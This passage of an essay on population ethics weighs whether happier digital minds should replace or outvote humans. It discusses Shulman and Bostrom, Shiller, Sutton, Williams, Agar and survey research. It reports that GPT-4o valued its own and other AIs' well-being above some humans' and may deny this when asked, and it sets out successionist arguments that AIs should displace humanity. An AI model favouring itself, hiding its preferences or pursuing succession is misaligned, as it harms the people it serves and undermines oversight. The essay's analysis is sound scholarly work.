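If digital minds also had equal votes, they would have a majority in this example after thirteen months and two-thirds of the votes a month later. They could then change the basic income or the laws that protect human property. To prevent this, the government would have to restrict their reproduction or their rights, but similar restrictions on humans would normally be unjust.

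Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept if humans could reproduce as quickly as digital minds. If anyone could put garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would probably make parents show that they could support their children, or limit births with permits. If people could make adult copies of themselves before an election, the law might make each person share one vote with all their copies. Such rules would not discriminate against digital minds, since they would apply to anyone able to reproduce that quickly.

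This is a good answer to the problem of sudden population growth, but it doesn't secure humans' share forever. Digital minds could outnumber humans even if they reproduced slowly, and a fair rule about copies would still give each independent mind a vote. This answer also doesn't explain why humans should keep resources that would do others far more good.

### Minds that agree to the arrangement

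Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve human rights and privileges. These minds would design later generations to want the same, so humans would be safe even if digital minds controlled the government. They compare this to protecting minorities who are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. They think the case for human privileges would be stronger if the digital minds approved of those privileges.

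The objection is that their approval would be engineered. Parents try to pass on their values, but a child can argue with them and may end up disagreeing. Many people would be much more uneasy about parents who altered a child's genes to make it obedient. That child would have had no part in forming some of its most important attitudes.

Shulman and Bostrom give two replies. First, a digital mind may lack the natural starting point that parents can leave alone in a human child, so its programmers must give it some preferences. Second, an engineered child might have deeper wishes that conflict with the ones its parents chose, and grow up feeling guilty or frustrated. Designers might be able to avoid this in a digital mind by making its preferences consistent, or by adding only a mild concern for humans that doesn't interfere with the rest of its life.

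The reply about inner conflict shows that the minds need not suffer, which is an important point in the proposal's favour. The reply about starting points is weaker, because even if programmers have to choose some preferences, they don't have to choose ones that benefit themselves. Consent usually helps to justify an arrangement because people could have refused it. But if designers can make minds that approve of giving humans 0.01% of the resources, they can presumably make minds that approve of giving humans 99.99%. The approval would make either arrangement more stable, but it wouldn't be evidence of which was fairer.

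Hendrycks suggests an approach called identity engineering, which would give AI systems a different reason to care about people. In the weighted sum of well-being described earlier, each being's weight reflects how much of the agent's identity it carries. An AI that had shared years of projects and private memories with someone would count that person's well-being as partly its own. Memories that few others hold would matter most. Concern for people would grow out of the relationship, so nobody would have to instill approval of human privileges directly.

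This is closer to how humans come to care about one another, though designers would still choose what the AI remembers and whom it meets. It would also protect people with close ties to an AI better than it would protect others, and it might not protect even them from a super-beneficiary. If an AI counts a friend's well-being at a tenth of its own, but can get a thousand times as much well-being from the same resources, keeping them is ten thousand times better by its own standard than giving them to the friend. The friend gets a share only if the AI's own returns diminish, or if losing the friend would deprive it of something that more resources could not replace.

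## Whether humans may favour themselves over happier successors

Even if a world full of digital minds would contain more well-being than any world with humans in it, humans might still be entitled to prefer their own kind, much as parents may feed their own children first. The philosopher Derek Shiller regards this preference as a bias we should try to set aside, while Bernard Williams thought it was a respectable part of human ethics.

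### Shiller's argument

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should bring about its own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the planet's resources. The argument has five premises:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for happiness.
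2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
4. The resources that support humans would produce better lives if we spent them on artificial creatures.
5. Humanity could die out without much cost to the people alive at the time.

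Shiller takes the first two for granted and defends the third, the Future Beneficence Principle, by comparing it with a principle about harm. Most people agree that we should not make ourselves a little better off by doing far greater harm to later generations. If each option brings different people into existence, no future person's life gets better or worse, and we only choose between a population with more well-being and one with less. This weakens the objection that harming the future is worse than failing to help it. Shiller adds that most big policies will do both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly adopt any of them.

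The bioethicist Julian Savulescu holds that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Shiller extends this principle to artificial children.

Shiller's proposal is gentler than anything a pleasure maximizer would choose. It rules out force and suicide. Each generation could have fewer children than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. People could keep the right to have children, and Shiller leaves open whether replacing ourselves is a duty or just "the good and decent thing". If every couple had one child, a population of eight billion would shrink to about one person after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. A pleasure maximizer would regard most of that time as wasted. It would also accept any loss to living humans that was smaller than the successors' gain, while Shiller's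 principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little.

One of three objections Shiller answers is that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. Shiller replies that the designers of humanity's successors could include as much imperfection as is good for them, even gambling problems or insecurities that usually spoil their search for love. Shiller thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount, and adds that nobody teaches children to handle money badly so that they will value financial security more later.

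Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to design a good life from scratch than to repair bodies and minds that evolved for survival, and even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species. Shiller finds it about as plausible that artificial creatures should replace all animal life on Earth, since wild animals suffer so much.

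The premise about how much humans would lose seems the weakest. Shiller argues that the last humans need not feel despair or loneliness, but people also want grandchildren, and want what they care about to outlast them. Being denied these could be a great loss even to someone who dies in comfort. The loss might be smaller if people came to see artificial creatures as their heirs. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that having such heirs could make our lives more meaningful, partly because humanlike lives would continue after our deaths. But that is a reason to have artificial offspring as well as human children, not a reason to stop having children.

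Shiller accepts that some readers will treat the conclusion as proof that a premise is false. They could deny that we will ever know whether we have created artificial minds, which Shiller calls a very reasonable position. But better theories of the mind might one day remove that doubt, and these readers would then need another reply.

### Successors who might feel nothing

Many people who welcome AI successors have reasons that do not depend on well-being. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, gave some in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable. He argues that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over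 time.

Patel accepted all of this, but it is only a prediction. Sutton's reason for welcoming succession comes from the history of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now designing other intelligent things. People can have intelligent children without understanding intelligence, but designers who understand it can change it. Sutton warns people not to feel entitled to a good future just because they were here first. In the abstract of the talk *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

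Sutton suggested that we could choose to see AIs as our offspring. Patel replied that this would not be enough to make us comfortable, since the Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton also suggested that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, because people who refuse will lose power anyway, and they might also cease to exist. Truthdig's critical article *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

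In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, accuses Sutton and Google's co-founder Larry Page of "playing dice with humanity's future". He thinks it should be a crime to build AI systems that could overpower us and are designed to have their own self-interest. One can agree with him without thinking that humans matter more than machines. Even if a few researchers are right about which future is best, it does not follow that they may risk everyone else's lives to bring it about.

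Sutton has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. If such systems have interests, this is a serious point. But humans could free them without agreeing to be replaced by them.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective about successors. He runs an interview series on how to define and create a "worthy successor", which TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* also discusses. The page for his episode *Martin Rees* describes the cosmologist's belief that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. According to the episode's title, we should step aside if the machines are conscious. This brings Rees closer to Shiller, though a conscious machine that never enjoyed anything would still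 add nothing to total pleasure. In January 2026, Faggella and Wright (2026) discussed whether AI sentience matters and which kinds of succession to avoid.

In September 2025, Faggella held a symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a 2026 article by Sigal Samuel for Vox, reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain just a tool for humans. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that view.

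Arguments from intelligence or evolution can favour very different successors than a total-pleasure objective would. A civilization of brilliant machines that explored the galaxy but felt nothing would fit Sutton's history of the universe, but a pleasure maximizer would value it no more than a dead planet. Hedonium would be ideal for the pleasure maximizer but a strange outcome for anyone who hoped that intelligence would keep growing.

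*A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* tries to persuade people who hope for such growth to prefer humans. It relies on the Lindy effect, the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last much longer. Life has developed from primordial soup into modern civilization, while AI has a much shorter record of improving itself, so it may be more likely to stagnate. The rule is crude, since every new technology has a short record at first. The argument also gives a pleasure maximizer no reason to keep humans, because the maximizer would not care if the successors stagnated in bliss.

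### Williams and the point of view of the universe

Sutton asks people to stop thinking as humans and take "the point of view of the universe". Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, argues that there is no such point of view. People used to believe that humans had a special place in the cosmos, as its finest creatures or its most wretched sinners. Williams thinks those who feel insignificant beside the vast universe make the same mistake, because they suppose we have failed some cosmic test. In his view, humans are important to humans, and we need not claim more than this to give one another special care.

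One objection is that "it's a human being" is no better a reason for favouring someone than "he's white". Williams replies that racists have rarely relied on race alone, and when they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about people's intelligence or morals. By contrast, if we hear that a fire has trapped some human beings, we send help without asking about their abilities. Language and culture set us apart from other animals, but insects are remarkable too, and thinking that culture matters more is another human preference.

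*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) reports an objection from Savulescu, whose principle Shiller borrows: racists could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no further justification. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, and that our concern for humanity can be deep even if we might have lacked it. This is a fair defence of Williams's description, but the depth of an attitude cannot justify it, because racism would be just as wrong if it were equally deep.

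Savulescu also argues that we can recognize that suffering is bad without taking a cosmic point of view. Grau thinks Williams would reject the underlying idea that we can have reasons that do not depend on anything we care about. But a hedonist can agree that the universe is indifferent and reply that the successors' pleasure would matter to the successors themselves. Williams's argument therefore weakens Sutton's case more than Shiller's.

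Williams has another argument against impartial theories. Some of them appeal to an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering. Williams thinks such an observer would experience "an unendurable nightmare" and want to annihilate the planet. He concludes that we cannot care equally about all suffering and stay sane. But an observer who also felt everyone's pleasures might react differently, and Shiller's successors would have far less suffering to take on.

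At the end of the essay, Williams imagines aliens, wiser and better than we are, who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. People who think that only mental capacities matter might feel obliged to help the aliens. Williams thinks the only question left is which side you are on. He compares loyalty to our species with loyalty to a culture under threat, but acknowledges that such loyalties often come with lies and violence. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes his warning that hopes for self-improvement "can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred".

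The same article argues that truly moral aliens would leave us alone, but that depends on what their morality is. If they were trying to maximize total pleasure, they might replace us and believe they were right to do so.

Grau does not try to decide how much our humanity should count. Loyalty to humanity could be a good reason to defend the Earth but a poor reason to keep other beings out of a hundred billion galaxies.

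### Plastic forests

*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, among the strongest recent attacks on succession, separates two views. Control successionists want AIs to make the important decisions, while experiential successionists think a world in which only AIs feel anything could be better than ours. A pleasure maximizer has to accept the experiential view if AIs can feel enough pleasure, but cares who is in charge only if that affects how much pleasure there is.

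The essay compares successionists to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones. The plastic version can have more of any quality you say you love in the forest, such as greenness or birds, yet you might still prefer the real one and have trouble saying exactly why. The same could happen if we tried to define happiness or love and then had an AI maximize whatever we had defined. Physical measures of value have a similar problem, since maximizing entropy, for example, would mean a universe of dispersed gas. The essay accuses Faggella of avoiding this problem by inventing a new word, "potentia", for what he values.

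A commenter replied that plastic is just a bad replacement for a forest. A better forest might have redwood-sized trees that grew peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and no mosquitoes. Most American forests are already poor substitutes for the ones loggers cut down, so loyalty to whatever is there now seems misplaced. Similarly, people who had known a wise and compassionate AI for years might prefer it to any child they could have, without relying on a formula for value.

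The commenter is right that the plastic forest example does not rule out better successors. But the same person would not want the improved forest to replace every other forest, because variety also has value. The reply is therefore a better argument for adding successors than for removing humans.

The essay's remedy is "territoriality", the idea that people may defend their part of the universe and pursue their own goals without first proving that this is optimal. The commenter answered that AI companies could say the same about their business, and AIs about the whole universe. If everyone pursues their own goals, humans could lose control without anyone violating their rights. This is a serious problem for partiality, because even if each side may favour its own members, we still need a way to decide what each side may keep.

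### The same privilege between human groups

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any privilege that humans claim over digital minds by asking whether we would accept the same privilege between human groups, or whether it would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Many people once thought such privileges were obviously justified and used them to oppress other humans.

Some kinds of favouritism are widely accepted. Governments, for example, spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners who would benefit more. Perhaps we may also give more to members of our own communities. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could be members too. An AI that has advised a town for years might then have a stronger claim to the town's help than a human stranger in another country.

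They also consider two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** what two beings are made of makes no difference to their moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** the same is true of how the two beings came into existence.

An exact computer simulation of a human brain, with the same experiences, would have the same moral status as the original. Two principles support this: when minds function alike and have the same experiences, neither what they are made of nor how they came to exist affects their status. Neither principle applies when comparing a human with a super-beneficiary, which functions differently and may have very different experiences. Shulman and Bostrom think we may owe different treatment to minds unlike ours, but they warn that this cannot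 justify treating a mind worse when the difference gives it a higher status or weightier needs.

The principles also concern status, and equal status does not determine who should get what. Parents can believe that all children have equal status and still feed their own first, and a total utilitarian can give a super-beneficiary everything while believing that it has the same status as a human.

Comparing human groups can also support humans' claims. Suppose Edgeworth had been right about differences in capacity, and one group of people got a thousand times as much pleasure from food as anyone else. Hardly anyone would conclude that everyone else should starve. We could therefore adopt a rule that nobody has to give up what they need to live just because someone else would enjoy it more. This rule does not mention species, so it would also protect an ordinary digital mind from a more efficient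 one. But it protects only what people need, so it would not entitle humans to keep a galaxy they were not using.

### Not creating and not sharing

Humans could avoid the conflict by never creating beings with stronger claims than their own. Nicholas Agar makes a similar argument in *Humanity's End* (2010), which is mainly about radically enhanced humans. Agar thinks posthumans would threaten the value that human relationships and culture have for humans, and that we are therefore permitted to prevent posthumans from existing.

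Agar later wrote about "post-persons", whose moral status would be higher than ours, making them super-patients in Shulman and Bostrom's terms. Many people think we may sacrifice animals for important human benefits, and post-persons might be equally justified in sacrificing us. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) quotes Agar's view that this would be so bad that we must try to prevent it if there is "a moderate probability" of it. A total-pleasure objective gives no weight to moral status, but a super-beneficiary could have as strong a claim as a post-person because it would gain so much.

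In *The perils of post persons*, Sparrow finds Agar's conclusion very sensible and wonders how writers such as Bostrom can be so cheerful about becoming obsolete. That description fits Bostrom's later work with Shulman less well, because there they try to secure a share for humans.

*Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* objects that Agar overlooks the difference between permissible and impermissible harm. For example, a better candidate who gets the job you wanted harms you without wronging you. If enhanced people were also morally better than us, they would be unlikely to harm us impermissibly, so we would have no reason to prevent their existence.

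We can have good reasons to avoid creating someone who would have a legitimate claim on us. A couple might decide against a third child because it would be entitled to their support, and they would rather spend the money on the two they have.

It also seems easier to justify not having the child than having it and leaving it hungry, because a hungry child has a complaint, while nobody exists to complain about never having been conceived. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this idea by saying that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and we have a duty not to if they would harm people who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that this protection has a gap when the harm would fall only on later generations, because the decision would probably also change which humans were born, as in Singer's climate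 example.

The less we count the well-being of beings who do not exist yet, the easier it is to justify not creating them. Suppose some resources would give an existing human one unit of well-being or a digital mind 1,000. If the digital mind already exists, we can justify keeping the resources only by giving each unit of the human's well-being at least 1,000 times as much weight. If the digital mind does not exist yet, and we count a new being's well-being at a hundredth of an existing being's, the human's well-being still needs a further tenfold weight. If new beings' well-being counts for nothing, we need no further justification for not creating the digital mind. On the total view, whether the digital mind exists yet makes no difference.

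Many people believe that it is wrong to create miserable beings but not obligatory to create happy ones. This belief usually favours caution, but some versions also require us to keep the future's total well-being above zero. If the future contained a great deal of suffering that nobody could prevent, we might then have to create happy super-beneficiaries to offset it.

The distinction between not creating super-beneficiaries and not sharing with them also supports Shiller's argument. If we do not wrong the digital minds we decline to create, we do not wrong the humans we decline to create either. People who want humanity to continue therefore need a reason to have human children that does not apply equally to creating super-beneficiaries. The kind of loyalty Williams describes might be such a reason.

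Once super-beneficiaries exist, humans need a different defence for favouring themselves. Many theories that recognize rights hold that giving away your possessions is admirable but not required, and that nobody may take them from you to produce a better result. That would let humans keep what they own, but would not settle who should get resources that nobody owns yet.

Agar's approach works only if everyone follows it. If one company creates super-beneficiaries, even people who opposed creating them will have to decide what to share with them. The company might owe the super-beneficiaries more than anyone else does, since it chose to create them knowing what they would need.

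## What people, experts and AI systems judge

Both sides appeal to what most people would accept. Parfit says most people reject Z, and Narveson's slogan about making happy people is supposed to express common sense. Psychologists have tested some of these claims, mostly on paid online participants in the United States and Britain.

### Adding happy people

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and rated how adding one more person would change it, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, so participants thought the first was about as good as the second was bad. This counts against the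 idea that most people find it neutral to create happy people. But someone can think a happy child makes the world better without thinking that anyone has a duty to have the child.

In a follow-up, 369 participants rated a happy newcomer 5.64 in an empty world and 4.74 in a world that already contained ten billion neutral people. On the total view, the newcomer adds the same amount of value to both worlds. The wording of the question may also affect the ratings. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint.

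The newcomers in these questions took nobody's place, so the answers don't show whether participants would accept replacement. Another of the nine experiments came a little closer by having 213 participants compare two happy civilizations, only one of which could come into existence. The small one always had 1,000 people at +100, which the researchers defined as the best bliss imaginable. Some participants had to answer quickly and others had to think hard. Scores below 4 favour the small civilization and scores above 4 favour the large one.

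| Large civilization | Total happiness, compared with the small one | Quick answers | Careful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 90 times | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 70 times | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 50 times | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 500 times | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.9 | 3.6 |

A strict believer in the total view would answer 7 every time, and a strict believer in the average view would answer 1. Participants' answers fell in between, and moved towards the total view when they thought carefully. But making the large civilization 10,000 times larger barely changed their answers. This might be because people are bad with large numbers. In earlier research, people would pay about as much to help 2,000 birds as to help 200,000. But someone who cares about the average also has a good reason to ignore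 population size, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

Neither civilization existed yet, so choosing one did not mean killing the other. Participants' concern for average happiness would not protect humans from replacement, because happier successors would raise both the average and the total.

The case for a utility monster depends on how intense its pleasure is. Caviola and colleagues found that participants took intensity into account, but far less than the total view does. They asked 356 people what percentage of a population must be happy for its world to be better than no world at all. If "extremely" means 100 points on their scale and "mildly" means one, a population of extremely happy and mildly unhappy people has positive total happiness once about 1% are happy. Participants wanted 62%. When the happy people are mildly happy and the rest suffer extremely, the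 total is positive only if more than 99% are happy, but participants wanted 82%.

This question was about whole populations, not about sacrificing many people to one being. The scale also ended at the greatest bliss anyone can imagine. If Parfit was right that nobody can imagine the life of Nozick's utility monster, the scale did not cover it.

David Reinstein, who summarized two expert evaluations of the research, called it a strong start that needs follow-up. One useful follow-up would let participants spend the same resources either on creating a happy person or on helping someone who already exists.

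### Losing humanity

Schubert and colleagues also adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. The first difference involves more deaths, but the second includes the loss of humanity's whole future.

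The table shows the percentage of participants who thought the second difference was greater, in a British sample of 1,251 and an American sample of 855. The percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes in another order.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes kill people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophes kill zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophes make people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
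| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and much happier future | 77% | 67% |

Without prompting, most people thought mainly about the victims. The sterility version is the most like Shiller's proposal, because humanity dies out without anyone being killed. In this version, twice as many British participants thought losing the future mattered more, but the increase among Americans was not statistically significant.

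The last version shows that many people care how good the lost future would have been, but it leaves open whether that future has to be human. The happy future in the question was a human one, and participants were also told that extinction would end all human knowledge and culture. They may have wanted to save the happiness, the culture or the species. Adding a fourth outcome, in which all humans die and even happier digital minds inherit human culture, could separate these motives. If participants thought this was almost as bad as ordinary extinction, that would show they cared mainly about humans.

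People who work to prevent extinction answer differently. Schubert and colleagues recruited 71 people who considered preventing extinction the most important cause. Even without a prompt, 24 of the 28 who gave the usual ranking in the basic version thought the second difference was greater. The sample is small, but it suggests that the people most involved in the subject give future lives more weight than most people do.

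For *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (2024), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. Someone who counted all the happiness of future generations would probably set a much lower threshold. This study was also about extinction without successors.

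### Favouring our own species

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reported six studies with 2,217 participants, most of whom put humans before animals, even animals described as having equal or more advanced mental capacities. The researchers concluded that people were mainly responding to species itself. This is good evidence that what Williams called the human prejudice is common, and it suggests that many people would also favour humans over cleverer machines. But an animal with a better mind does not necessarily get more pleasure from the same resources, so the studies are better evidence about attitudes to super-patients than to super-beneficiaries.

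Adults may have learned some of their preference for humans. In *Becoming speciesist*, Caviola and Wilks (2025) gave children and adults dilemmas about humans and monkeys with different cognitive capacities. Children were less likely than adults to put humans first. Participants also tended to favour individuals with higher capacities, whatever their species, though children did so less consistently. These two preferences would conflict if people had to choose between a human and a machine more intelligent than any human.

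Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, examine the position that Nozick called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". They find that ordinary people object to killing animals for a greater good, but less strongly than they object to killing humans. People may therefore be more willing to accept Singer's argument for pigs than for persons, though even their weaker objection to killing animals conflicts with a strict total view.

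### How much these judgements count

When utilitarianism conflicts with people's intuitions, either may be wrong. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask which it is for many kinds of conflict. One way to answer is to look at where an intuition comes from. If we favour our own species because this helped our ancestors survive, we would probably do so whether or not it was justified, so the feeling is weak evidence that humans matter more.

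However, this argument also applies to utilitarians. Our ancestors survived partly because they sought pleasure and avoided pain, so evolution can also explain the belief that pleasure is good. A hedonist who trusts that belief needs a reason to trust it more than loyalty to humans.

It is also unclear why careful thought moved participants towards the total view. Their first answers may have been mistakes, or the instruction to think hard about a question full of numbers may just have encouraged them to multiply. In a related experiment with 825 participants, only 47% recognized that 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 people at +40 have the same total happiness. Even people who calculate the total correctly still have to decide whether it is what matters.

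In an online discussion, *The psychology of population ethics*, one of the researchers who worked on the population experiments said that they mainly aimed to describe what people think, and that working out the ethical implications would require a separate project. The results are most useful for assessing philosophers' claims that common sense supports a theory. For example, they make it harder to defend neutrality about happy lives by saying that nearly everyone accepts it.

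### Experts and people who build AI

The 67 experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad made predictions about digital minds and did not judge whether replacement would be good. Their median estimates were a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. Many of the experts expected the combined capacity of digital minds for welfare to grow rapidly. Some thought it could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind.

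A billion humans is about an eighth of humanity, so a takeoff of this size would greatly change the calculation for anyone trying to maximize total pleasure. But the forecasts estimate the combined welfare capacity of digital minds, not how efficiently they would use resources, so they don't show whether any of these minds would be super-beneficiaries. A large capacity for welfare can also mean a large capacity for suffering.

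There is less information about whether people in the AI industry want successors. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports the researcher Andrew Critch's personal estimates, which are not survey results. He thinks roughly 10% of people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they believe machines will be morally better than us and will improve the universe by replacing us. He thinks about 5% are persuaded by the argument that AI will be fitter for survival.

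The essay treats the 10% as a sign of how common utilitarian thinking is in AI companies. But believing that AI will be morally superior is different from believing that it will feel more pleasure. Someone could welcome wise and honest successors without caring how much pleasure they felt.

The essay's stronger argument is that utilitarians could be dangerous without wanting anyone to die. Suppose they can choose between a safe human future worth one unit and a gamble that leads either to a digital future worth a million units or to extinction, worth zero. Anyone who maximizes the expected total should gamble if the chance of success is above one in a million. AI Frontiers also claims that the vast majority of the public rejects this worldview. The experiments on favouring humans partly support that claim, but the participants who thought it good to add happy people accepted one important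 part of the total view.

### Trade-offs in language models

Researchers can put similar choices to AI systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. In one pair, the choice was between saving a child from a terminal illness and saving an AI model's weights from permanent deletion. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers repeated the questions in both orders and looked for the utilities that best predicted the answers. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x):

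- probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the formula predicts that the model will choose each half the time. The larger the difference, the more consistently the model should choose the outcome with the higher average. The formula worked best for large models, whose choices rarely formed cycles such as x over y, y over z and z over x.

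To compare lives, the researchers varied the number N of people in each group and fitted a curve:

- utility = a × ln N + b

The researchers then worked out how many lives in one group had the same utility as a given number in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and one atheist's life about ten Christian lives. In comparisons of years of well-being, the model valued its own above that of a middle-class American, and that of other AIs above that of some humans. If asked directly, the model may deny having such preferences.

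These preferences differ from those of a total-pleasure maximizer. GPT-4o gave its own well-being extra weight, as if it were a super-patient, whereas a total-pleasure maximizer would count equal amounts of well-being equally. The fitted utility curve also rises by the same amount each time the number of lives saved doubles, whether from one to two or from a million to two million. On the total view, utility should rise in proportion to the number of lives saved, so saving 200 is twice as good as saving 100. But the curve's shape may partly reflect how easily the model distinguishes numbers, since the method infers utility from how consistently the model chooses.

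The exchange rates are also sensitive to small errors. If two groups have the same a, the rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. If a is 0.2 and d is 0.46, the rate is ten to one. An error of 0.1 in d would change it to about six or sixteen to one. If the groups have different values of a, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake, so a rate for small numbers may not hold for millions.

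To check whether the utilities were stable, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, reworded them, added typing errors and put them after long software logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, which is good evidence that the overall ranking was not random. But an exchange rate depends on the gap between two particular outcomes, and that gap can change a lot without much effect on a correlation across many outcomes.

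When the models had no clear preference, their answers often depended on the order of the options. GPT-4o tended to choose A, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. The researchers interpret this as how the models express indifference, and average over both orders to cancel the effect. That is reasonable, but a model that can choose only A or B cannot answer that the lives are equally valuable. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exchange rates may not apply to systems in late 2026.

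Larger models had more similar utilities. The researchers suspect that this is because the models' training data overlap, in which case the models may just share the same biases. Agreement that grew with capability would be some evidence that the models were right if they had reached it independently.

Developers can also deliberately change a model's preferences through training. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the votes of a citizens' assembly whose members a larger model had simulated using profiles from US census data. Developers could use the same method to train a model to prefer the greatest total pleasure or to put humans first. The model's answers would then reflect that training, so they would not show which preference was correct.
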